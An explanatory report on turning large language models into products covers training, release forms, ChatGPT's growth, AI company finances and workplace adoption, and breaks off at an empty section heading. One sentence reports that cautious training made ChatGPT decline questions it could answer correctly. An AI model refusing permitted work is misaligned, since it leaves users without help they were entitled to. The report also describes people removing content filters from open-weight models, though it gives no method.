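# Turning large language models into products: what it changes in social and economic life, and why release timing matters for safety

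## What was released, to whom, and since when

A large language model is a computer program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a given passage. On 30 November 2022, the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on such a model, to the public for free. Four years later, more than a billion people use it every week, and several other companies each have hundreds of millions of users for their own assistants.

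Since then, it has remained an open question whether, and how much, selling these systems changes how people live and work. It is also unsettled whether when and how a model is released (early or late, to a few or to everyone, free or paid) makes the technology safer or more dangerous. Both questions depend on what a company does when it "releases" a model, because it can have one for months before anyone outside uses it, and can then provide access in very different ways.

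### From text predictor to chatbot to agent

The core of a language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, software feeds the network text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, described the result as a complex map of how likely words are to appear together in a given context. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has about 175 billion parameters, and its training text included all of Wikipedia, two large collections of books and much of the web. To answer a request, the program produces a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. It uses this same procedure to translate, summarise and write computer code.

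A model with only this training is awkward to use. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Kahn reported that OpenAI had trouble getting GPT-3 to produce exactly what a user wanted. The remedy was further training, which OpenAI (2022) described in its launch post. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both user and assistant, and the company trained the model to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several answers to the same message. OpenAI used these rankings to build a reward model, a second program that estimates how highly a person would rate an answer, and over several rounds adjusted the chatbot towards answers with high estimates. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

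OpenAI credited the method with large reductions in harmful and untruthful output, and added a filter to warn about or block some unsafe content. Measures that stop a released model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals and filters, are called safeguards. The company also said that ChatGPT still sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, partly because the reinforcement stage had no source of truth to check against. Training it to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

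An agent is a language model connected to tools. The model only produces text, but the software around it executes some of that text as commands (to search, open a page or run a program, for example) and adds the results to the text the model continues from. This repeats until the task ends. Because an agent can act, its mistakes can have effects well beyond a wrong answer. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", a more developed kind of agent. According to *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (Mediasat, 2026), a dot is always on and acts without a prompt. It monitors the user's connected email and calendar for changes and browses websites on its own remote computer. With permission, it can also sign in to the user's accounts and pay for purchases, though the user confirms every payment.

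### Training, internal use, release and adoption

A model's training, internal deployment, release and adoption are easy to confuse. Internal deployment means that the company's own staff use the model, release means that the company makes it available to anyone outside, and adoption means that people start using it. The model behind ChatGPT belongs to the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022. OpenAI released the chatbot to the public at the end of November, and it gained its first million users within five days.

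Kahn reported that OpenAI was already testing the stronger GPT-4 by January 2023, when the public was still discovering ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the best model a company uses itself and the best one the public can use. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, because outsiders cannot examine models without access to them.

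Some trained models are never released. When ChatGPT appeared, The Decoder's article *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* mentioned two similar chatbots. DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, had built Sparrow, which was also trained with human feedback and could search the internet, but decided against releasing it for security reasons. Google's own LaMDA was available only in a test environment. Similar systems therefore existed in several laboratories by late 2022, and OpenAI's launch changed who could use one far more than what was technically possible. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the debut of GPT-6.1 Astra and instead released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper and nearly as capable model, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*.

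### The forms of access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed the ways of releasing a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open. A more open release makes it easier for outsiders to audit and study a system, but harder for its developer to control the risks. More closed releases concentrate power in a few well-funded companies.

Access to large language models commonly takes six forms. Internal use is limited to the developer. Trusted access is a stage between internal use and public sale in which only vetted organisations may use a model or its riskiest functions. An API (application programming interface) is a paid connection that lets other companies' software use a model that stays on its developer's servers. A chat service offers the model through a web page or app, and its free tier is open to people who don't pay. With open weights, the developer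 publishes the model's parameters for download.

| Form of access | Who can use the model | What the developer can see | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff of the company that built it | Whatever it chooses to log | Yes |
| Trusted access | Vetted organisations | Requests and answers, as long as the model stays on its servers | Yes, on the same condition |
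| API | Businesses and programmers, and the public through their products | Traffic from each customer, but often little about the people behind it | Yes, customer by customer |
| Paid chat service | Anyone who subscribes, where the service operates | Conversations, account and payment details | Yes, account by account |
| Free tier | Anyone who can reach the service | Conversations, with less to identify the person | Yes, though a blocked user may come back under a new account |
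| Open weights | Anyone with the files and sufficient hardware | Nothing that happens on other people's machines | No |

The last row, where the weights can be downloaded, differs most from the others. While a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor accounts for risky behaviour, cap the number of requests and change the safeguards quickly. Anyone who downloads the weights can weaken or remove content filters, as Solaiman noted, and nobody can recall the files. Access is somewhat limited because the largest models do not run on an ordinary home computer. Open models are still widely used. The Korea Times, in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), described businesses turning to open models, particularly Chinese ones, to save money.

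A release may also reach more people than the developer intended. A company that vets its users cannot fully monitor whether they share a screen or a password, and if it gives them the weights, it cannot tell who receives a copy. In 2022, Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages and at first offered it only on the company's own servers, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

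Solaiman's order differs from the table's in one place. She counts an API as more open than a chat page, because it gives researchers more insight into the model. The chat page is more open if the measure is how many people can use the model, since it requires no programming. Which model users get often depends on what they pay. In August 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free accounts, while subscribers had the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*.

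Developers also combine these forms over time. In a staged release, they release a model in steps, to wider groups or in more capable versions, with checks between the steps. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019 and again in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, which, according to the company's announcement, went first to a limited set of organisations. The selected examples below are all from OpenAI and include every form of access in the table above.

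| Date | Model | Form of access |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Staged over nine months, ending in open weights |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | API |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT, on GPT-3.5 | Free chat service |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Paid chat service; API with a waiting list |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Free tier, paid chat service, API |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Free tier, paid chat service, API |
| Summer 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Free tier (Luna), paid chat service (Sol) |
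| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Trusted access, then paid chat service and API |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Chat service |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal use only; public release cancelled |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra | Chat service |

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI first conceived of the chat interface as a way to improve its language models, because conversation supplies constant feedback for reinforcement learning. A team began building on that idea in early 2022. The first testers were lukewarm. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that people did not know what to talk to the chatbot about. The company turned for a while to expert chatbots for particular professions, but had trouble there too, partly because it lacked suitable data. It then decided to release the general chatbot to the public, by Brockman's account almost as a last resort. He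 admitted that he had doubted it would work.

Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, later recalled a debate over whether the project was worth the effort, in remarks that OODA Loop reproduced. The company was short of processors at the time and largely thought of itself as a maker of tools for developers and businesses. Sam Altman, the chief executive, argued for trying it because he thought there was something important and personal about exchanging text with a model.

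OpenAI released the chatbot as a "research preview" and made it free during that period. It wrote that it wanted users' feedback on the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses, especially on harmful outputs that could occur in ordinary use, and it offered prizes of up to $500 in API credits for useful reports. The post also called the launch the latest step in the company's "iterative deployment", the policy of releasing successive models often so that developers and society learn from each. A free service open to all fits that purpose because it draws a wider range of people and requests than a paid one. Kahn observed that OpenAI was also raising money at the time, which the company said was a coincidence.

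The launch was a minor event inside the company. Many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice it, according to an account quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2023). Others bet on how many people would try the chatbot in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a report in The Atlantic cited by Capital Brief. The true number was at least ten times that. Altman said in January 2023 that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything".

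### Growth and present scale

ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December 2022, according to figures from the investment bank UBS cited by ITIF (2023), a technology policy think tank in Washington. UBS estimated 100 million monthly users for January, which made ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer application up to that time, Reuters reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023). TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram two and a half years. UBS based its estimate on data from Similarweb, an analytics firm, so this widely cited figure is approximate.

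By OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 250 million in October 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026, according to figures collected by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The number more than tripled in the year to October 2025 and grew by about half in the year after. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had projected, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), which relayed a report attributing the delay to stronger competition and a backlash against GPT-5.

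Three different figures of "a billion users" circulated for OpenAI's products in 2026. In May the ChatGPT app reached a billion monthly users. At the end of July OpenAI announced a billion active users across all its products, including its programming tool Codex. In August it claimed a billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone. The weekly figure is a stricter measure, because a person who opens the app once a month counts in every monthly total but in few weekly ones. Google reported a billion monthly users for its Gemini app in August 2026, and Meta had claimed more than that for its assistant a year earlier. As TVN24 pointed out, such monthly figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly ones.

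None of these counts includes everyone who uses a model through another company's software. Traffic through OpenAI's API gives some idea of that use. OpenAI (2025) reported six billion tokens (words or fragments of words) a minute in October 2025, and four million developers who had built on its models. In 2026 it reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute. Token volume doesn't show how many people use the models, however, because one agent working on a long task can use as many tokens as a great many short conversations.

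The newest user figures come from a press briefing on 2 December 2026. OpenAI again said that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and added that over 100 million people, or roughly one user in twelve, now pay for it, including business accounts. The rest use the free tier, and OpenAI has not said whether they will get dots, which so far come only with paid plans.

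## How a language model earns money

Every answer from ChatGPT costs OpenAI money, including answers to people who pay nothing. Most free internet services spend almost nothing on each additional visitor. A chatbot company therefore needs enough income from subscribers, businesses or advertisers to cover everyone's use and develop the next model.

The best public evidence on whether this works is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic makes the Claude models and is OpenAI's main rival. It filed this prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, ahead of its first public sale of shares, disclosing its accounts for the first time. OpenAI has not yet done the same.

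### Costs and sources of income

Developing a model is a fixed cost. The developer pays for researchers, data and months of computing before the first sale, and the amount doesn't depend on how much the model is later used. Each answer then adds an inference cost, which is the cost of the computing that produces it. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That was 55% of its revenue, down from 201% a year earlier.

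Subscriptions bring in a flat monthly fee. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor page, lists Claude plans at $20 a month and at $100 to $200 a month for heavier use. A subscriber who rarely opens the app is very profitable, while one who runs agents all day may cost more than they pay. API customers instead pay for each token, so income rises with use. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reported that Anthropic calls this its "pay-for-intelligence" model and expects such charges to remain the substantial majority of its revenue. Large companies can also sign contracts that reserve capacity at a fixed rate.

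Cloud providers also resell models. Amazon and Google offer Claude to their cloud customers and keep part of the price. Their platforms accounted for 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to Reuters figures cited in 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026). Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explained that Anthropic counts the full amount billed to the customer as revenue and the cloud provider's share as a sales cost. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud provider keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue. A company that counted only its own share would report $80 on the same sale, so Anthropic's reported revenue is 25% higher for the same profit.

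Advertising is the newest source of income. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and shows them to users on the free tier and on Go, a cheap subscription. About 26% of responses included an ad by late August, according to Similarweb data reported in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. Anthropic has refused to put ads in Claude.

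### When a free tier pays for itself

For a chatbot that people use directly, the monthly margin per user is:

margin = (paying share × price) + advertising income per user − inference cost per user

OpenAI has not published all the numbers needed to fill this in, so the following example mixes reported figures with assumptions. The paying share is one in twelve, from the company's count of December 2026. Advertising was bringing in about $2 billion a year before the holiday shopping season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Spread over 1.2 billion weekly users, that is 14 cents a month each. The average price is assumed to be $15 a month, since some subscribers have the cheaper plan. The result is:

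margin = (1/12 × $15) + $0.14 − inference cost = $1.39 − inference cost

The service covers its running costs as long as answering the average user costs less than $1.39 a month. At $1, OpenAI would have about $470 million a month left for training, staff and everything else. At $2, it would lose about $730 million a month, and more users of the same kind would increase the loss.

This does not show whether the free tier is worth having, because some subscribers would have paid without it. Assume that a subscriber's own use costs $5 a month, which leaves $10. The eleven free users per subscriber together bring in about $1.67 a month if all advertising income is credited to them. How much each free user can cost then depends on how many people subscribed because of the free tier.

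| Subscribers who would not have paid without the free tier | Highest monthly cost per free user at which the free tier pays for itself |
|---|---|
| All | $1.06 |
| Half | $0.61 |
| None | $0.15 |

At present, advertising alone would support only very light use, but that could change. OpenAI told investors in April to expect $100 billion of advertising revenue by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). With today's number of users, that would be about $7 a month each, and advertising would cover the cost of the free tier even if no free users subscribed. A company can also cut costs by giving free accounts a smaller model, as OpenAI does.

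Figures for the cost of free users are scarce. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) cites internal Anthropic projections reported by The Information. The company expected to keep 50% of its 2025 revenue after server costs if it counted only paying users, and 47% if it also counted free users. On revenue of about $4.7 billion, the difference is roughly $140 million. Free users are probably a much heavier burden for OpenAI, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses.

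Anthropic doesn't show ads, so it needs another reason to serve people who don't pay. In its prospectus, it calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", as quoted in The New Republic (2026). In marketing, the funnel is the path from first contact to purchase, and the most people enter at the top. Anthropic claims that people who like using Claude privately push for it at work, where a team adopts it first and then the whole organisation does. Dropbox, Slack and Zoom described their free tiers to investors in much the same way.

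Free accounts could plausibly pay for themselves if some of them lead an employer to become a customer. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. If half of that $100,000 is left after the cost of inference, one such customer covers a year of use for more than 4,000 free users who each cost $1 a month. Press reports on the prospectus don't include the number of these customers that began with an employee's private account, and a company selling shares has an interest in presenting its free users as future income.

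The formula also leaves out feedback from free users, which OpenAI gave as its reason for making ChatGPT free at launch. The investment research firm Morningstar treats this feedback as a commercial advantage. Its *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026) describes a loop in which use improves the models and tools, and these improvements attract more use.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's revenue grew about ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025. The figures below up to June 2026 come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile* (2026). Those for the third quarter come from an amended prospectus of 2 November, reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). US rules require a prospectus to include audited annual accounts but allow unaudited figures for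 part of a year.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | $0.55 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | $42.0 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | $80.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | $23.3 billion |

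The operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed revenue. For 2025 it includes a $1.5 billion legal settlement. The net loss is far larger because of the way Anthropic raised money. Amazon, Google and other backers provided part of their funding as convertible notes, a form of debt that later turns into shares. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) explain in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that these notes became more valuable as the company did, and that accounting rules treat the increase as a loss because the notes are a liability.

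Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may later exchange the loan for 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $300 billion, the investor's claim is worth $3 billion, so the company records a $2 billion loss, although no money has left its accounts. In the first half of 2026, such changes in value made up $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss.

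The company had spent little of the money it had raised. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. In the first half of the year, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, according to the newsletter thezvi's reading of the prospectus.

Whether Anthropic is profitable depends on the quarter and on how profit is measured. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, but it lost $693 million over the half-year, so it must have lost about $1.7 billion in the first quarter. It lost money again in the third quarter. These standard figures don't match Morningstar's statement that Anthropic made an operating profit in both of the first two quarters. On an adjusted basis it earned $1.6 billion over the half-year, but that figure excludes the shares it pays employees,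 which are a cost to its other shareholders. The adjusted margin fell from 19% of revenue in the second quarter to 15% in the third, according to the research firm Sacra.

### OpenAI's revenue and advertising

The figures for OpenAI come from company statements, leaks and estimates. OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, according to CNBC sources cited in The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*. That was almost three times Anthropic's revenue. By the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic was ahead, with $11.6 billion to OpenAI's $6.7 billion, though part of that lead may come from Anthropic counting cloud sales in full. OpenAI also depends more on consumers. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in the spring that about 60% of revenue came from consumers and 40% from companies.

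In August OpenAI put its total run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, at over $40 billion. Its second-quarter revenue scaled the same way would be about $27 billion, so either sales rose by around half during the summer or the company based its figure on an unusually good period.

A run rate can differ widely from actual income, as OpenAI's advertising figures show. The company announced an advertising run rate of $1 billion on 31 August, but had probably booked only about $330 million by then, according to an estimate in Digiday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads business hits $1 billion run rate* (2026). On 3 December Friar put the run rate at $3 billion. 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？* reported that she had extrapolated this figure from Cyber Monday alone, one of the busiest days of the year for American online shops, and that she said she did not want to oversell it.

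OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026. Even if ads earned at an annual rate of $2 billion from September to November and keep up their Cyber Monday pace through December, the year's total will be about $1.1 billion. The advertising business has still grown fast since it started in February, and it now has over 100,000 advertisers in about 90 countries.

### Short commercial lives and falling prices

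A model earns most of its money soon after release. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, an article on the prospectus. That figure is second-hand, but usage data show a similar pattern. Vercel, a software company, runs a gateway that gives developers access to models from many suppliers. A typical model's use on the gateway peaks within four weeks of launch, and its half-life is about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026). Vercel's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably change models faster than the market as a whole.

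Developers who use a model through an API can often switch to another by changing the model's name in their program. They can therefore adopt a better or cheaper model within days, which leaves a supplier only a few months to recover what it spent on the old one and puts it under pressure to release models quickly. A model that cost $2 billion to develop and sold for six months would have to bring in about $330 million a month above its inference cost to break even.

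A company can keep its customers even when a model is soon replaced, since the replacement often comes from the same company. Anthropic reported that a group of existing customers was spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Still, its revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and thezvi attributed this partly to models that users liked less than OpenAI's. Some customers also objected to the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in June, according to Mint's *The AI price war is heating up*.

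The price of processing text fell by 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in the autumn of 2026, according to Morningstar data cited by Yeni Şafak. In July 2026, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot all released cheap, competitive models within eight days, which Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* described as the start of a price war. OpenAI cut one of its prices by 80% that month, and Anthropic lowered the price of its Opus models by 20% in September.

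Models with open weights push prices down further, because many companies can sell access to the same model. They trail the best closed models by only a few months. On Vercel's gateway, their share of tokens rose from 13% in April to 56% in the September report, according to TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed* (2026). But they accounted for only 14% of spending, so customers paid about eight times as much per token for closed models. Many firms evidently use a cheap model for routine tasks and an expensive one for difficult work.

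### Computing contracts

Prices and customers can change within weeks, but data centres take years to build. Anthropic has to reserve computing capacity long before it knows how much its customers will use. Reserving too much or too little is costly. In the spring of 2026, demand for its programming tool, Claude Code, exceeded capacity and caused frequent outages.

Reported totals for Anthropic's commitments range from about $417 billion to $895 billion because they count different things. The lowest, from Yeni Şafak, covers payments that Anthropic owes no matter how its business does. Muppidi and Hirsch's tally of up to $807 billion includes contracts that Anthropic can end early, such as a SpaceX lease that it can end from 2027 with 90 days' notice. The highest is the total for purchases and leases in the amended prospectus. The largest contracts include $111 billion with Google and $110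 billion with Amazon, both payable "regardless of actual usage".

Yeni Şafak calculated that the $417 billion equals nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026. At the third quarter's pace it equals about six, so the result depends heavily on growth. The near-term obligations are a better test. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. To keep computing costs at or below 55% of revenue, their share in the first half of 2026, the company will need revenue of about $127 billion a year, nearly twice the third quarter's pace. Its cash could cover a shortfall for a while, and in November it sold shares for a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

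### The dispute over a bubble

Sceptics expect language models to become a commodity, a product that buyers choose by price because one supplier's version is as good as another's. In their July 2026 essay *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur explain that this is likely because the leading models differ little, customers can switch easily, and suppliers can change their prices at will. Competition should then push the price of an answer towards the cost of producing one more. That price would cover inference but leave almost nothing for training, so a company could sell more every month without ever recovering its fixed costs.

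If AI earns less than expected, debt and fixed contracts would spread the damage. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. The International Monetary Fund fears that such a shortfall would bring a "triple whammy" of falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives, Yeni Şafak reported. AI stocks have accounted for nearly three quarters of this year's gains in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to The New Republic.

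Anthropic also depends on a few large customers, with five bringing in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Many customers have no long-term contract. The company warned in its prospectus that customers could cut their spending or move to cheaper or open models, as The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reported.

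Anthropic's recent results are the main evidence against the claim that models can only sell at cost. Its computing costs fell sharply as a share of revenue while prices were dropping. In late 2025 it was aiming for $15.2 billion in revenue for 2026, and it passed that in the first six months. Customers also still pay for quality. In July, Anthropic had 30% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but 65.1% of the spending, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI'* (2026). By these shares, its tokens cost on average over four times as much as other suppliers' tokens.

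Revenue from a language model grows only if use grows faster than prices fall. After a 90% price cut, customers would have to use ten times as many tokens for revenue to stay level. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks total spending would hold up even after such a cut if use keeps growing at its present pace. On Vercel's gateway, spending rose 37% in July although the average price per token fell 13.6%. If a 90% price cut left revenue level, profit would still fall unless the inference cost per token fell as fast as the price, because the provider would be processing ten times as many tokens.

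People who call the industry a "bubble" may mean that the business cannot support itself or that investors are paying too much, and the two claims need different evidence. Anthropic's second-quarter profit is evidence against the first claim, but it is weak evidence because a loss followed, and OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. On the second claim, the offer price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion with all potential shares included, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors who bought at that price could be disappointed even if the business stays sound for years.

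Narayanan and Kapur expect the companies to escape the commodity trap by moving from models to products, such as software built into a firm's daily work that is hard to replace. Anthropic is doing this with Claude Code. If this strategy succeeds, the companies will earn lasting profits because their customers can no longer leave easily, and the competition that has made models cheap will weaken.

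## How far use has changed work and the economy

A language model starts to change the economy when a worker uses it to finish a task in less time. The employer then has to turn the saved time into more output, better output or a smaller payroll. Once many employers do this, total output, prices and the number of jobs change.

The effect of a language model can stop at any step between an employee's access to it and a change in the wider economy. Employees may ignore the tool or use it only for minor tasks. A programmer may write code twice as fast, but customers get nothing sooner if the code then waits a week for a colleague's approval. An accountant who finishes a report an hour early may spend the hour on email, without improving the firm's results. A firm may also produce more and fail to sell it. Higher output can raise or lower employment, because cheaper work sometimes leads customers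 to buy so much more that firms need additional staff. So far, the evidence is strongest for the early steps, such as use and faster work, and weakest for the last ones, such as sales and employment.

### How many firms and workers use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. Each round goes to 200,000 firms out of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share of firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tracker of the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share averaged 40.7% over the latest six rounds.

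Older Census figures are much lower, partly because the bureau asked a narrower question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest firms said yes in September 2025. The bureau then asked about "any of its business functions", and by February 2026 about 30% said yes. On 19 October 2026, after an executive order, it changed the questionnaire again to refer to "Super Intelligence or SI". A sudden rise or fall in the newest results could therefore come from the new name.

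Firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and about the same share was using it by the end of June. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The autumn figure was slightly above that range.

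Firms that use AI are larger on average, so counting firms understates the share of workers they employ. Around the turn of the year, 18% of firms used AI, but they employed 32% of workers, according to the Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in only three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. Some employees also use AI at firms that have not adopted it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in a November 2025 survey of individuals, about 41% said they used generative AI for work.

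Other sources give far higher numbers for firms. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, based on an index by Ramp, a corporate spending company. Ramp counts only its own customers, who are probably much keener on AI than the average firm, since its figure is higher than the Census figure even though it leaves out free tools. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of 2,473 small businesses surveyed by Goldman Sachs use AI, but all of the owners had attended the bank's training programme. Only 15% of them had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

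### From a faster task to a finished product

In most experiments on single tasks, AI saves time. More than 5,000 customer-support agents resolved 15% more problems per hour after their company gave them an AI assistant, and the less experienced agents resolved about 30% more, according to Social Europe's *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*. Programmers in controlled experiments finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. But in a field study of experienced open-source developers, AI slowed them by 19%.

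*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for checking before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

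The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools and kept rising as the developer used them more.

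The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so part of the gain may come from busy people using it more. Two stricter methods, which compare each new user only with people who had not yet started, gave gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. They also call the company a favourable case, because it paid for unlimited use. By April the company was spending $856 per developer per month on one of its AI tools, or roughly $19 per pull request.

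The typical pull request nearly doubled in length, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The company withdrew no larger a share of changes than before, which is some reassurance about quality, but this figure misses faults that surface months later.

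Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of such a gain reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared their later activity. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The effect shrinks at each stage between commits and a product.

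| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, a firm needs both in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and higher values mean easier replacement. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

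output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles and human work stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even if the amount of code grows indefinitely, output rises by only 26%, because human work then limits it.

People also do not necessarily use more software when more is released. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find them. The data leave out software that companies write for themselves. This omission matters because about a third of firms in a McKinsey survey had decided against buying some software because they could build it with AI.

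The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it increases total output. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) examined over 30 million commits with a program trained to recognise AI-written code. AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but this had raised total code output by only 3.6%.

### Profits and the productivity J-curve

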